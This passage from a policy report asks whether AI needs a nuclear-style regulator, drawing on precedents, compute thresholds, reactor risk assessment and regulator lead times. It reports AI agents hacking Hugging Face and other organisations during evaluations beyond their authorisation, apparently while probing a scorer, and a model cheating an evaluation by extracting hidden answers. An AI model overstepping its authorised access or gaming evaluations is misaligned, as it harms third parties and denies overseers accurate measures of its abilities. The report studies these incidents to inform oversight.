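The 1990 Act's definition of an embryo was less durable because it referred to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Cloning became a practical possibility for humans after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. In 2001 a court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament quickly banned using them to start a pregnancy. Higher courts later decided that the Act had covered them. Scientists can now make embryo-like structures from stem cells, which raises a similar question about what the law covers. An AI law that regulated training could have the same problem if developers found another way to produce a dangerous system.

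The 14-day limit is also hard to change because it is in an Act of Parliament. The HFEA has recommended extending it, arguing that research after the second week could help explain miscarriage and birth defects, but it must enforce the current limit unless Parliament changes it. Some opponents object to all embryo research, and others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before Parliament extends the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule, and in July 2026 the HFEA expected the council's report that autumn.

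The main weakness of this precedent for AI is that the 14-day rule settled a moral disagreement about what embryos are owed and was never meant to prevent accidents. A committee can draw that kind of line without any data, but a safety limit set without data could be in the wrong place and get people killed.

### Spaceflight's learning period

In 2004 a privately built craft, SpaceShipOne, carried pilots to the edge of space and back, and companies hoped to sell tickets soon. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, from regulating the safety of people aboard passenger spacecraft, with a few exceptions, such as practices that had already caused a serious injury. Companies must tell passengers about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle, and passengers must agree in writing.

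Supporters call this a learning period. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares it with the early years of aviation, when companies improved their aeroplanes quickly and regulators later banned "proven unsafe practices rather than imagined practices". Broughel takes a similar view of AI, and the error objection would recommend roughly this approach in practice.

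No passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight by May 2025, although a test flight in 2014 killed one crew member and injured another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. That record covers few flights. Accidents killed the crew on 2 of the space shuttle's 135 missions, a rate of about 1.5 percent. A spacecraft equally dangerous would have a 47 percent chance of completing 50 flights without a fatal accident (0.985^50), so 50 flights without one would be weak evidence that a spacecraft was safer than the shuttle.

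The learning period has also been hard to end. It was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* reports that RAND, which the FAA had hired to make an independent assessment, also concluded that the ban should expire, though it noted that companies still had significant work to do on voluntary standards. Major industry groups wanted more time, and Congress granted it. A ban on regulation can therefore become hard to remove too, because the companies that benefit from it will ask for extensions.

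A learning period also does not ensure that the regulator learns. The FAA did not set up a committee to recommend passenger-safety rules until April 2023, 19 years after the ban began. That year, it estimated that it could publish a final rule about five years after the ban ended, so passengers may fly without such rules into the 2030s even if Congress lets the ban expire.

Congress let spaceflight passengers judge the risk for themselves, but it never let companies judge the risk to people on the ground. The FAA has licensed launches throughout, and a company must show that its rocket is safe enough for the public before it can fly. The rules protected people who had not agreed to the danger more strictly than those who had. If an AI system helped somebody release a pathogen, nearly all the victims would be people who had not agreed to the danger. Spaceflight is therefore a better precedent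 for letting consenting adults use an unreliable chatbot than for leaving frontier models unregulated.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and required chatbots to identify themselves as machines. It had no separate requirements for developers of general-purpose models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-3 almost a year earlier.

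EU governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires every developer of such a model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

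These duties applied from August 2025, but nobody could punish a developer for ignoring them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act gives the Commission most of an NRC analogue's powers but not the strongest one, because it does not require a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

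The law's high-risk rules, which the Commission planned from the start, will now take effect later than the rules that legislators added in a hurry. The high-risk rules should have applied from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When it proposed the delay, the Commission tied it to unfinished technical standards that companies would need in order to comply.

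People who think early regulation is premature can cite the 2021 draft as a good example of the error objection, since officials spent years on a law that left out the technology's most important product. People who want to start early can answer that Europe had binding duties for frontier developers in place less than three years after ChatGPT appeared because it already had a bill to put them in. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law four years after ChatGPT. Both points are right, but the second depends on luck, because if the EU had passed the Act in 2022, it would have had to start a new law to cover the models behind ChatGPT.

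It is too early to say how well the Commission will use its new powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the office responsible would probably have too few people and too little money. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Why a computing threshold wears out

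European legislators used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which models should face the strictest duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring developers of models above 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. By most outside estimates, no model had reached that level when Biden signed the order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold.

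Training compute has advantages as a legal measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, officials can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. A law could hardly use dangerousness instead, because nobody can measure it in advance.

The trouble is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a certain ability needs C₀ operations today, and better methods cut that requirement by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

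C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose g is 3, which is in line with some published estimates for language models. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, because 3³ is 27. A developer could build a model with that ability using less than a twentieth of the 2023 threshold, and would not have to report it to the government. To keep covering models with that ability, officials would have to cut the threshold roughly tenfold every two years.

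DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, did better than GPT-4 on many tests but would be below the European threshold for training compute, while GPT-4 would be above it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a sixth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier.

Better training methods are not the only problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects several other ways in which training compute can mislead a regulator:

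- A model can do better on hard problems if it spends more computation on each answer, which does not count as training.
- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get similar abilities for much less.
- Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation but can change what a model does.

The same paper quotes a researcher, Hooker, who thinks fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

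That may be too harsh, depending on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. But if the purpose is to watch the few most advanced developers, whose models may do things nobody has seen before, the threshold has to rise, because chips get cheaper and dozens of ordinary companies will eventually pass 10^26. If a legislature sets one number without stating its purpose, its regulator can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

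*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the number as an initial filter, which is a more defensible use. The threshold determines only which developers have to test their models and talk to the regulator, and the test results determine what else they must do. The filter can be crude as long as officials can also choose to regulate a model that falls below it. Under the EU Act, the Commission can change the threshold or decide that a smaller model poses systemic risk. Biden's order also let the commerce secretary update its definition, but the next president cancelled the whole scheme, which required only his signature.

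### What the better outcomes share

| Case | What existed at the start | What the rule or body could require | What happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Laboratory machines; no power stations | Licences for radioactive material | Several states have licensed projects | Final federal rule due by the end of 2027 |
| Seabed mining | Known deposits and trials; no industry | Contracts, environmental rules and profit-sharing | Exploration, but no commercial mining | Mining code unfinished; American permits possible outside the Authority |
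| Embryo research | IVF; no way to grow embryos for 14 days | Licences and inspection, with a 14-day limit | Scientists reached the limit around 2016 | Limit unchanged; the regulator wants to extend it |
| Passenger spaceflight | One privately built craft | Launch licences, but few rules for passengers' safety | A few companies fly passengers | Ban on most passenger rules until January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Many narrow AI systems; GPT-3 | At first, duties by use; later, duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT appeared during negotiations | Model duties enforceable; high-risk rules postponed |
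| US compute threshold | By most estimates, no model above it | Reports on training, security and tests | The order did not outlast Biden's presidency | Revoked in January 2025 |

These cases cannot establish how often early regulation succeeds. Even with a random sample of six cases, two of them judged successful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. These cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because people still argue about them, whereas early rules that had no effect tend to be forgotten. Few people remember the Moon Agreement of 1979, for example, which called for an international body to govern mining on the Moon and has been joined by fewer than twenty countries. The cases are more useful for seeing how early rules go wrong.

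Embryo research has the best record of the six, and fusion looks promising. In both cases, regulators were overseeing related activities before the new technology arrived, and their inspectors already had relevant skills. The HFEA inspected IVF clinics, and the NRC and the states had been licensing radioactive material for decades, including at small fusion laboratories. The Seabed Authority had much less to inspect, and its members have spent most of their time negotiating.

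Both also based their rules on facts that were unlikely to change. Embryos still develop at the same pace, and a fusion reaction will always stop when its machine fails. A rule based on the current state of a technology, such as how much computation a capable model needs, starts to become outdated as soon as engineers improve the technology. AI may have few facts as stable as the timing of the primitive streak. One may be that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, however efficient training becomes.

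Someone also had the authority to decide on fusion and on the 14-day limit. The NRC's five commissioners could choose the fusion rules by vote, and Parliament could pass the limit over the objections of people who wanted either no research or no limit. At the Seabed Authority, by contrast, each member can hold up a decision that the others want. Having the authority to decide doesn't guarantee a good decision, and the NRC's commissioners may yet regret rejecting their staff's advice on fusion.

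It is still unclear how easy an early rule should be to change. The 14-day limit reassured the public partly because neither scientists nor the regulator could change it, but that is also why it is still in force after the regulator has recommended changing it. A computing threshold needs frequent revision, and each revision gives companies a chance to lobby for a weaker one. To deal with this, a legislature could write the threshold's purpose into the statute, for example to cover any model about as capable as the best of 2026, and require the regulator to publish a new number every year with its reasons. Companies could still argue about the number, but they would have to argue in public that their preferred number served the statute's purpose, which they could not change.

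## How far present AI resembles a reactor

Present AI has some features of a reactor but not others, although people on both sides of the argument about timing tend to assume that it has nothing like a reactor yet.

| Feature | Power reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable object | A machine at a fixed site | A file of weights from a known company, which others may copy or modify |
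| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Known failure mechanism | A few, which engineers can largely calculate | Recurring faults that nobody can predict from the design |
| Measurable hazard | Radioactive contents and an estimated accident rate | Test scores and the developer's own risk levels |
| Containment | Steel and concrete | Isolated computers, access controls and trained refusals |
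| Purpose | Heat, usually for electricity | Thousands of uses, some of them harmful |

### Objects and ingredients

A frontier model in training is nearly as easy to identify as a reactor. Its developer knows when training starts, which computers are running it and where the finished weights are. The model's hazards become harder to identify later, when people retrain it, connect it to other software or run many copies at once. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. An inspector who had watched only one copy answer questions might have missed that hazard. The NRC avoids a similar mistake by reviewing a whole plant, including its operators and procedures.

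Whether AI has a scarce ingredient is more disputed. Klyman and Piliero think advanced models need advanced chips much as bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and they consider this fortunate for anyone hoping to control AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are not comparable to uranium, even though a few companies dominate chip-making. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Hatz, citing work by Sastry and colleagues, also reports that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no close parallel to the release of a model's weights.

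Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of nuclear materials, whereas software leaves no such traces.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agency like the IAEA could stop AI spreading between countries, the main concern of both critiques, but they are much weaker objections to an NRC analogue. American utilities apply for licences because they could not build a power station in secret, and a company could hardly sell a frontier model to millions of people in secret either. The lack of a scarce ingredient matters more for open-weight models, which a developer abroad can publish and anyone can download.

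Both critiques also name the Food and Drug Administration as a better precedent for AI. Companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the same power to require prior approval makes the NRC controversial. Afina and Lewis would combine gradual releases with audits and risk assessments. They object to treating AI like a nuclear weapon, and someone could accept nearly all of their argument and still want licences for frontier models.

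### Failure, containment and purpose

By 1955 McCullough and colleagues could name three ways a reactor might release its contents, and could calculate a good deal about two of them. AI researchers can also name recurring failures, such as a model helping a malicious user or completing a task by means its developer never authorised, but they cannot calculate from a model's design when these will happen. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That explanation is useful, but it came after the attack. Reactor engineers had a similar problem with chemical reactions in a molten core. They knew these reactions could happen but could not predict how violent they would be.

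Containment is also weaker for AI than for a reactor. An AI agent can probe the limits of its test environment, unlike the gas and dust in a containment building, and a more capable agent will probably do it better. A stolen copy of a model also works as well as the original, whereas radioactive material that escapes disperses and decays.

A reactor's worst accident is the same whatever its electricity powers, but the harm from AI often depends on the user. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and that it has no separate "mode" for each use. AI Frontiers replies that many things make such weapons easier to acquire, including a larger supply of people with physics doctorates, and that governments do not regulate degrees as weapons. This comparison would not hold if one model could give expert help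 to millions of strangers at once, but AI Frontiers is right that in 2025 it was uncertain whether models gave that much help.

AI Frontiers also contrasts the value of nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, with the value of AI, which rises gradually. Reactors are in between, because the law defines them by whether they can sustain a chain reaction, but their hazard grows with power. Officials could still regulate them by measuring their power and setting stricter requirements for larger reactors.

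### What an imperfect analogy can teach

Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy overlook many of its uses. In the 43 works she reviews, scholars borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, look for policies that will not work for AI, and cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. These uses do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology, and the differences can also be informative. For example, researchers who saw that arms inspectors' methods would be hard to apply to software concluded that chips might be easier to monitor than models.

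This is a good defence of the research, but it gives limited support to an AI version of the NRC. Hatz included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, which would mostly have left out people who think the comparison is worthless. Three of her four groups of studies concern the early history of the technology, international security and international institutions. Only the fourth, on domestic safety regulation, deals with agencies like the NRC, and she describes it as relatively new and "quite optimistic".

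One proposal in that group, "affirmative safety" from Wasil and colleagues, would require a developer to demonstrate that its work keeps certain risks below thresholds officials set in advance. This resembles modern reactor regulation more closely than most proposals for AI do, but it also requires somebody to estimate the risk.

### How engineers estimate the risk of a reactor

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains how the NRC uses the results. Analysts start with a disturbance, such as a fire or a power cut, and follow the sequences of further failures that could turn it into an accident. They estimate how often each sequence would occur and add up the frequencies.

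Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, of power cuts. Suppose also that when both fail, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody restores power before the core is damaged. The frequency of this accident is

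0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

or once in 500,000 years. If a common-cause failure, such as contaminated fuel, disables both generators in another 0.1 percent of power cuts, the total rises to 0.000007 per year, or about once in 140,000 years. Most of the risk then comes from the shared fault, so buying better fuel filters may be more useful than buying a third generator that draws on the same tank.

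The sum over all sequences is the core damage frequency. Core damage means that enough fuel has overheated to release radioactive material that could seriously affect public health if it escaped. It is less severe than a full meltdown, and containment may still protect the public.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares national targets for core-damage accidents. The American objective is no more than one per 10,000 years of reactor operation. China and South Korea use the same figure for existing plants and one per 100,000 years for new ones. The Netherlands sets a limit of one per million years. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no number, so a country can regulate reactors without one.

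The American figure is a practical stand-in for a broader goal, which is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby people's existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. Engineers can estimate how often a core will be damaged, but others had to decide that 0.1 percent was acceptable.

Estimates of how often reactor cores are damaged are uncertain. Siu and colleagues collected figures for 61 American reactors and found an average of about 5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. With 94 reactors running, this would mean one accident in the country about every 210 years. Analysts who count the world's past accidents get higher rates. One such estimate, 4 per 10,000 reactor-years, would mean one every 27 years. Siu and colleagues object that counting ignores differences between designs and the improvements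 owners have made after accidents. Their objection is fair, though they were defending their own agency's method, and the eightfold gap is a good reason to treat any single figure with caution.

### Twenty years without a number

The United States licensed reactors for about two decades before anyone made a full estimate of this kind. The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, when more than fifty power reactors were operating. Earlier requirements rested mainly on experience, test results and expert judgment, as the University of Idaho explains. Regulators made up for what they did not know with wide engineering margins and several layers of protection.

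The study began as an attempt to reassure the public. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to prove that accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers lacked usable data and an accepted method. By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff then spent three years and $3 million applying fault trees to reactors. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

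His doubts were justified. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee, which praised the method but called some of the numbers "indefensible". The NRC disowned the study's executive summary for presenting tiny probabilities with far too much confidence. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important causes of meltdowns when most engineers were more worried about large pipe breaks.

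The study's list of possible failures was more valuable than its headline number, but officials who wanted to promote the technology advertised the number. An AI regulator under pressure to show that models are safe could easily make the same mistake.

Early nuclear regulators set rules before they could measure the risk of reactors, so governments could also regulate AI before they can measure its risk. But the nuclear regulators could at least estimate the size of the worst accident, as they did for the 1948 distance rule, and AI regulators cannot.

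### Why AI has no comparable figure

A risk assessment needs a clearly defined bad outcome so that occurrences can be counted. Core damage has a definition that engineers can apply to almost any water-cooled reactor. AI's possible disasters include a cyberattack on a power grid, help with a biological weapon and an agent that its developer can no longer control, which are too different to count together. It also isn't obvious how to turn a count into a rate. Reactor accidents can be counted per year of operation, but a million copies of a model might run for a minute each, and the danger may depend more on what they are connected to than on how long they run.

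Data would be a harder problem. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide good statistics, so analysts build their estimates from parts that fail often enough to study. Pumps in Ohio and Georgia, for example, are similar enough that analysts can use records from both. A neural network has no comparable parts to study separately, because its abilities come from billions of numbers acting together. A new version may also behave in ways nobody expected, so records from last year's model are a poor guide to this year's. Siu and colleagues object to treating all reactors as interchangeable, and their objection applies much more strongly to AI models.

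The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers look for whatever a safeguard misses. A generator, by contrast, does not fail more often because someone has read its safety analysis. Nuclear assessments have not solved this problem. France's target for new plants, for example, covers technical faults, human error and natural hazards but expressly excludes malicious acts. The same exclusion in an estimate of AI risk would leave out much of what people worry about.

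Analysts could still estimate narrower risks. A company could measure how often its agents leave their authorised area in a standard set of tests, or how long its staff take to notice. These figures would be more like the failure rate of a pump than the risk of a meltdown. Nuclear engineers also started with the failure rates of components, but they already knew how each component was connected to the rest of the plant.

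### Is AI reactor-like in 2026?

How far present AI resembles a reactor depends on whether "reactor-like" means that AI is in wide commercial use, that it has a clear legal boundary, or that its failure could cause a catastrophe.

Present AI clearly meets the criterion of wide use, and only a mass abandonment of AI products would change that. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, and AI has since become more common at work and at home. However, the most hazardous abilities are less widely used. OpenAI gives the public a version of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that refuses advanced hacking requests, and said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have its full abilities. A regulator might therefore still begin overseeing those abilities before society depends on them.

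The law can also single out frontier models reasonably well. California and the European Union already impose duties on their developers, and the largest companies have little doubt that they are covered. The verdict is yes, with one qualification. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a licence should cover how a company runs its models as well as the weights. The verdict would change to no if many small, cheap models working together turned out to be as dangerous as frontier models, because thousands of people would then need licences and officials could not find most of them.

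The potential for catastrophe is the hardest similarity to judge. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserved that level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That version addressed risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

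If the designation is right, Astra has an ability that could contribute to a disaster as large as a bad reactor accident. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided that its own model had crossed it. It may have been cautious about applying the designation, which limits what it can sell, or it may have welcomed the attention. The designation also covers only what can go wrong, not how likely a severe attack is or how much damage defenders would prevent.

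Agents from two laboratories have also broken into real organisations without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

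Sceptics can read these incidents as ordinary security failures. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and OpenAI had not isolated its agents properly. Competent engineers can correct both mistakes, and existing laws deal with companies that damage other people's computers. None of the incidents came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. On this view, the companies need better security staff, and a new regulator would add little.

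The sceptics are right that the causes were ordinary, but ordinary causes can lead to serious accidents. A valve that stuck open contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and a candle started the fire at Browns Ferry. After a serious incident, NRC analysts estimate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given everything that had already gone wrong, and a higher estimate generally leads to a larger investigation. The equivalent question about the AI incidents is what prevented something worse. The sceptics have a strong case if the agents were unable to do serious damage, but the incidents are much more worrying if the agents were able to and their task gave them no reason to. METR's finding that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer is evidence about their aims, but it is little evidence of how much damage they could have done.

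The best experiment on biological risk gives the sceptics more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. They attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled much of the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with about five in the other group (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

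This is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant either. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hindered people) to 2.62. We also can't infer much from the trial about trained biologists or the considerably more capable models of late 2026.

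The risk of catastrophe, then, is "plausible but not established" in cybersecurity and "unknown" in biology. A law can single out Astra, and its developer has come close to saying that a failure of Astra could cause a catastrophe. A regulator founded now might therefore have something reactor-like to regulate, though it was reasonable to assume otherwise when Altman testified in 2023.

Several kinds of evidence could settle whether present AI resembles a reactor. A larger repeat of the biology trial with current models would be informative whatever the result, especially if it included people with some training. In cybersecurity, independent examiners could test whether a model can disable a realistic copy of a hospital or power network while professional defenders try to stop it. Repeated success would justify treating the model as reactor-like. OpenAI would appear to have set its highest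 level too low if the model repeatedly failed, or if several years of wide access to models like Astra passed without a severe attack.

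## How long a regulator takes to build and when waiting is better

A new regulator could not review a reactor-like AI system immediately, even if one already exists. Its lead time runs from the decision to found it to the day its staff can competently review an application. A government loses little by waiting until a hazard is clear if the lead time is short, but with a long lead time, waiting may leave the hazard unregulated for years.

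### From the law to the first decision

The AEC issued its first construction permits for large private power stations in May 1956, about 20 months after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. It had to move quickly, because five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants by August 1955, according to Walker and Wellock. But Teller's committee had been reviewing reactors since 1947, so the lead time including that work was closer to nine years. The AEC was also hasty, approving the breeder reactor near Detroit three months after the first permits despite its own experts' doubts.

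Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, was faster still. Parliament passed its founding Act in November 1990, and the HFEA took up its licensing powers the following August. It could start within nine months because a voluntary body had been licensing the same kind of work since 1985.

The US Food and Drug Administration took much longer over tobacco. Congress gave it power over tobacco products in June 2009, and it made its first decisions on whether to allow new ones in June 2013. The agency had decades of experience with medicines, but it had to hire tobacco scientists and work out how to judge a product that is harmful even when it works as intended. By 2013 thousands of applications were waiting, and companies could keep selling many of the products while they waited.

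Three agencies are too few to show how long a regulator typically takes to build, but the two quick ones took over work that experts were already doing without a licensing law, while the slow one had to start a new field. A government can therefore shorten the lead time by having experts start the work before it decides whether to license anything.

### How fast a government can hire

Britain's AI Security Institute provides the best evidence on hiring AI specialists. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, joined the government in June 2023, the government's technology department had one AI researcher (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). The institute hired 23 researchers between October and February and began testing models before their release (*Third progress report*). By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers. The institute says it now has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

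A determined government can therefore build a competent testing team in about a year. A licensing office would probably take longer. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models, but they insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that no single test was enough. A licence is much like such a certificate, and officials would have to defend it in court.

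The work is also slow for experienced evaluators. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard evaluation on a new model. In 2026 it spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to answer one question, whether AI was speeding up the company's research. A single team working at that pace would need more than a year to answer the same question for five companies.

### How much AI changes in the meantime

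METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each task takes an expert.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
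4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's "50 percent time horizon".

A two-hour horizon means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner.

METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Recent models, including OpenAI's Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is a tenfold increase each year. Over the AEC's 20 months, it would come to

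2^(20/3.6) ≈ 47

so a regulator that took as long as the AEC might open to find models that could handle tasks nearly fifty times as long as the ones its founders had in mind.

There are good reasons not to take this literally. METR warned that its previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and its score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

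Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, he estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from the METR chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

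His objection is strong against anyone who reads a one-week horizon as a week of unsupervised work, but it is weaker as evidence that progress is slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but the measurements come from real work.

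The pace of AI development may be changing. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

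### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their prediction for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a strict regulator could make it wrong.

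The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. The experts' median date, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047.

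The AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the survey's, yet its forecasters think it could arrive about two decades sooner, so different definitions cannot explain the gap. Timing may explain part of it, because the experts answered the survey before METR examined Anthropic, and METR's findings were the largest single influence on the November forecast.

That forecast has also moved a great deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' statistical model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would progress as fast as they now think it had by November. It was reasonable for them to change their minds, but a legislature can hardly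 decide when to found an agency using estimates that move by a year within a few months.

None of these milestones marks the arrival of reactor-like AI. A model might cause a disaster by hacking long before it could replace a research team, and a company might keep an excellent automated researcher under control.

### A simple calculation

The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers. Suppose a hazardous technology will arrive in T years and a regulator takes L years to build. A government can start building the regulator now or wait until the day the technology arrives.

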